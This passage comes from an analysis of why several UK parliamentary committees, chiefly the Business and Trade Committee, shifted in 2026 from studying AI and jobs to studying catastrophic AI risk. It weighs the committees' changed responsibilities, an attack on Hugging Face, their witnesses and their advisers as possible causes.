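The best evidence for this comes from the Business and Trade Committee. Its *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) shows that it was finishing an inquiry into AI and jobs on 8 July 2026. Three months later, the committee was investigating catastrophic risk. Six of the seven MPs at the July session were still members in November, so a change of membership probably doesn't explain the shift.

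But the committee's responsibilities had also changed. In July the minister for AI moved from the old science and technology department to an enlarged business department, which the committee oversees. The committee's new name reflects this. The Hugging Face attack happened the same month, so it is impossible to say how much of the committee's new interest came from the attack rather than from its new responsibilities.

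The questions they asked mattered at least as much for the other committees. A committee that asks whether AI will cause extinction within three years will find little reason to say yes, even in Russell's evidence. A committee that asks whether the law protects people from AI will mostly hear about people AI has already harmed. The human rights committee published its report two months after the attack on Hugging Face without changing its priorities, which suggests that a dramatic event may have little effect on a report that is nearly finished and on another subject.

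Four cases can't separate these causes because they occurred together. The business committee's evidence included the 2026 incidents, former insiders led its evidence on catastrophe, and safety was one of its inquiry's main subjects. None of this was true of the other committees. Any one of these features, or any combination of them, could explain the result equally well.

The committees also differed in their members and advisers. One consisted of peers, two of MPs and one of both. A computer scientist advised the Lords inquiry, and a professor of law, ethics and informatics advised the human rights committee. Events probably helped to decide the question that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked, and the question helped to decide whom to invite. The committee said in its notice of 14 October that it was opening a long-term inquiry after whistleblower testimony, resignations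 and warnings from security officials.

The Lords committee could provide a much better comparison in February 2027, when its three-year forecast expires. It could ask the same questions again, recall Russell, Blunsom and Anley, and publish its new answers next to the old ones. If its view of existential risk changed, new facts would be the most likely reason.
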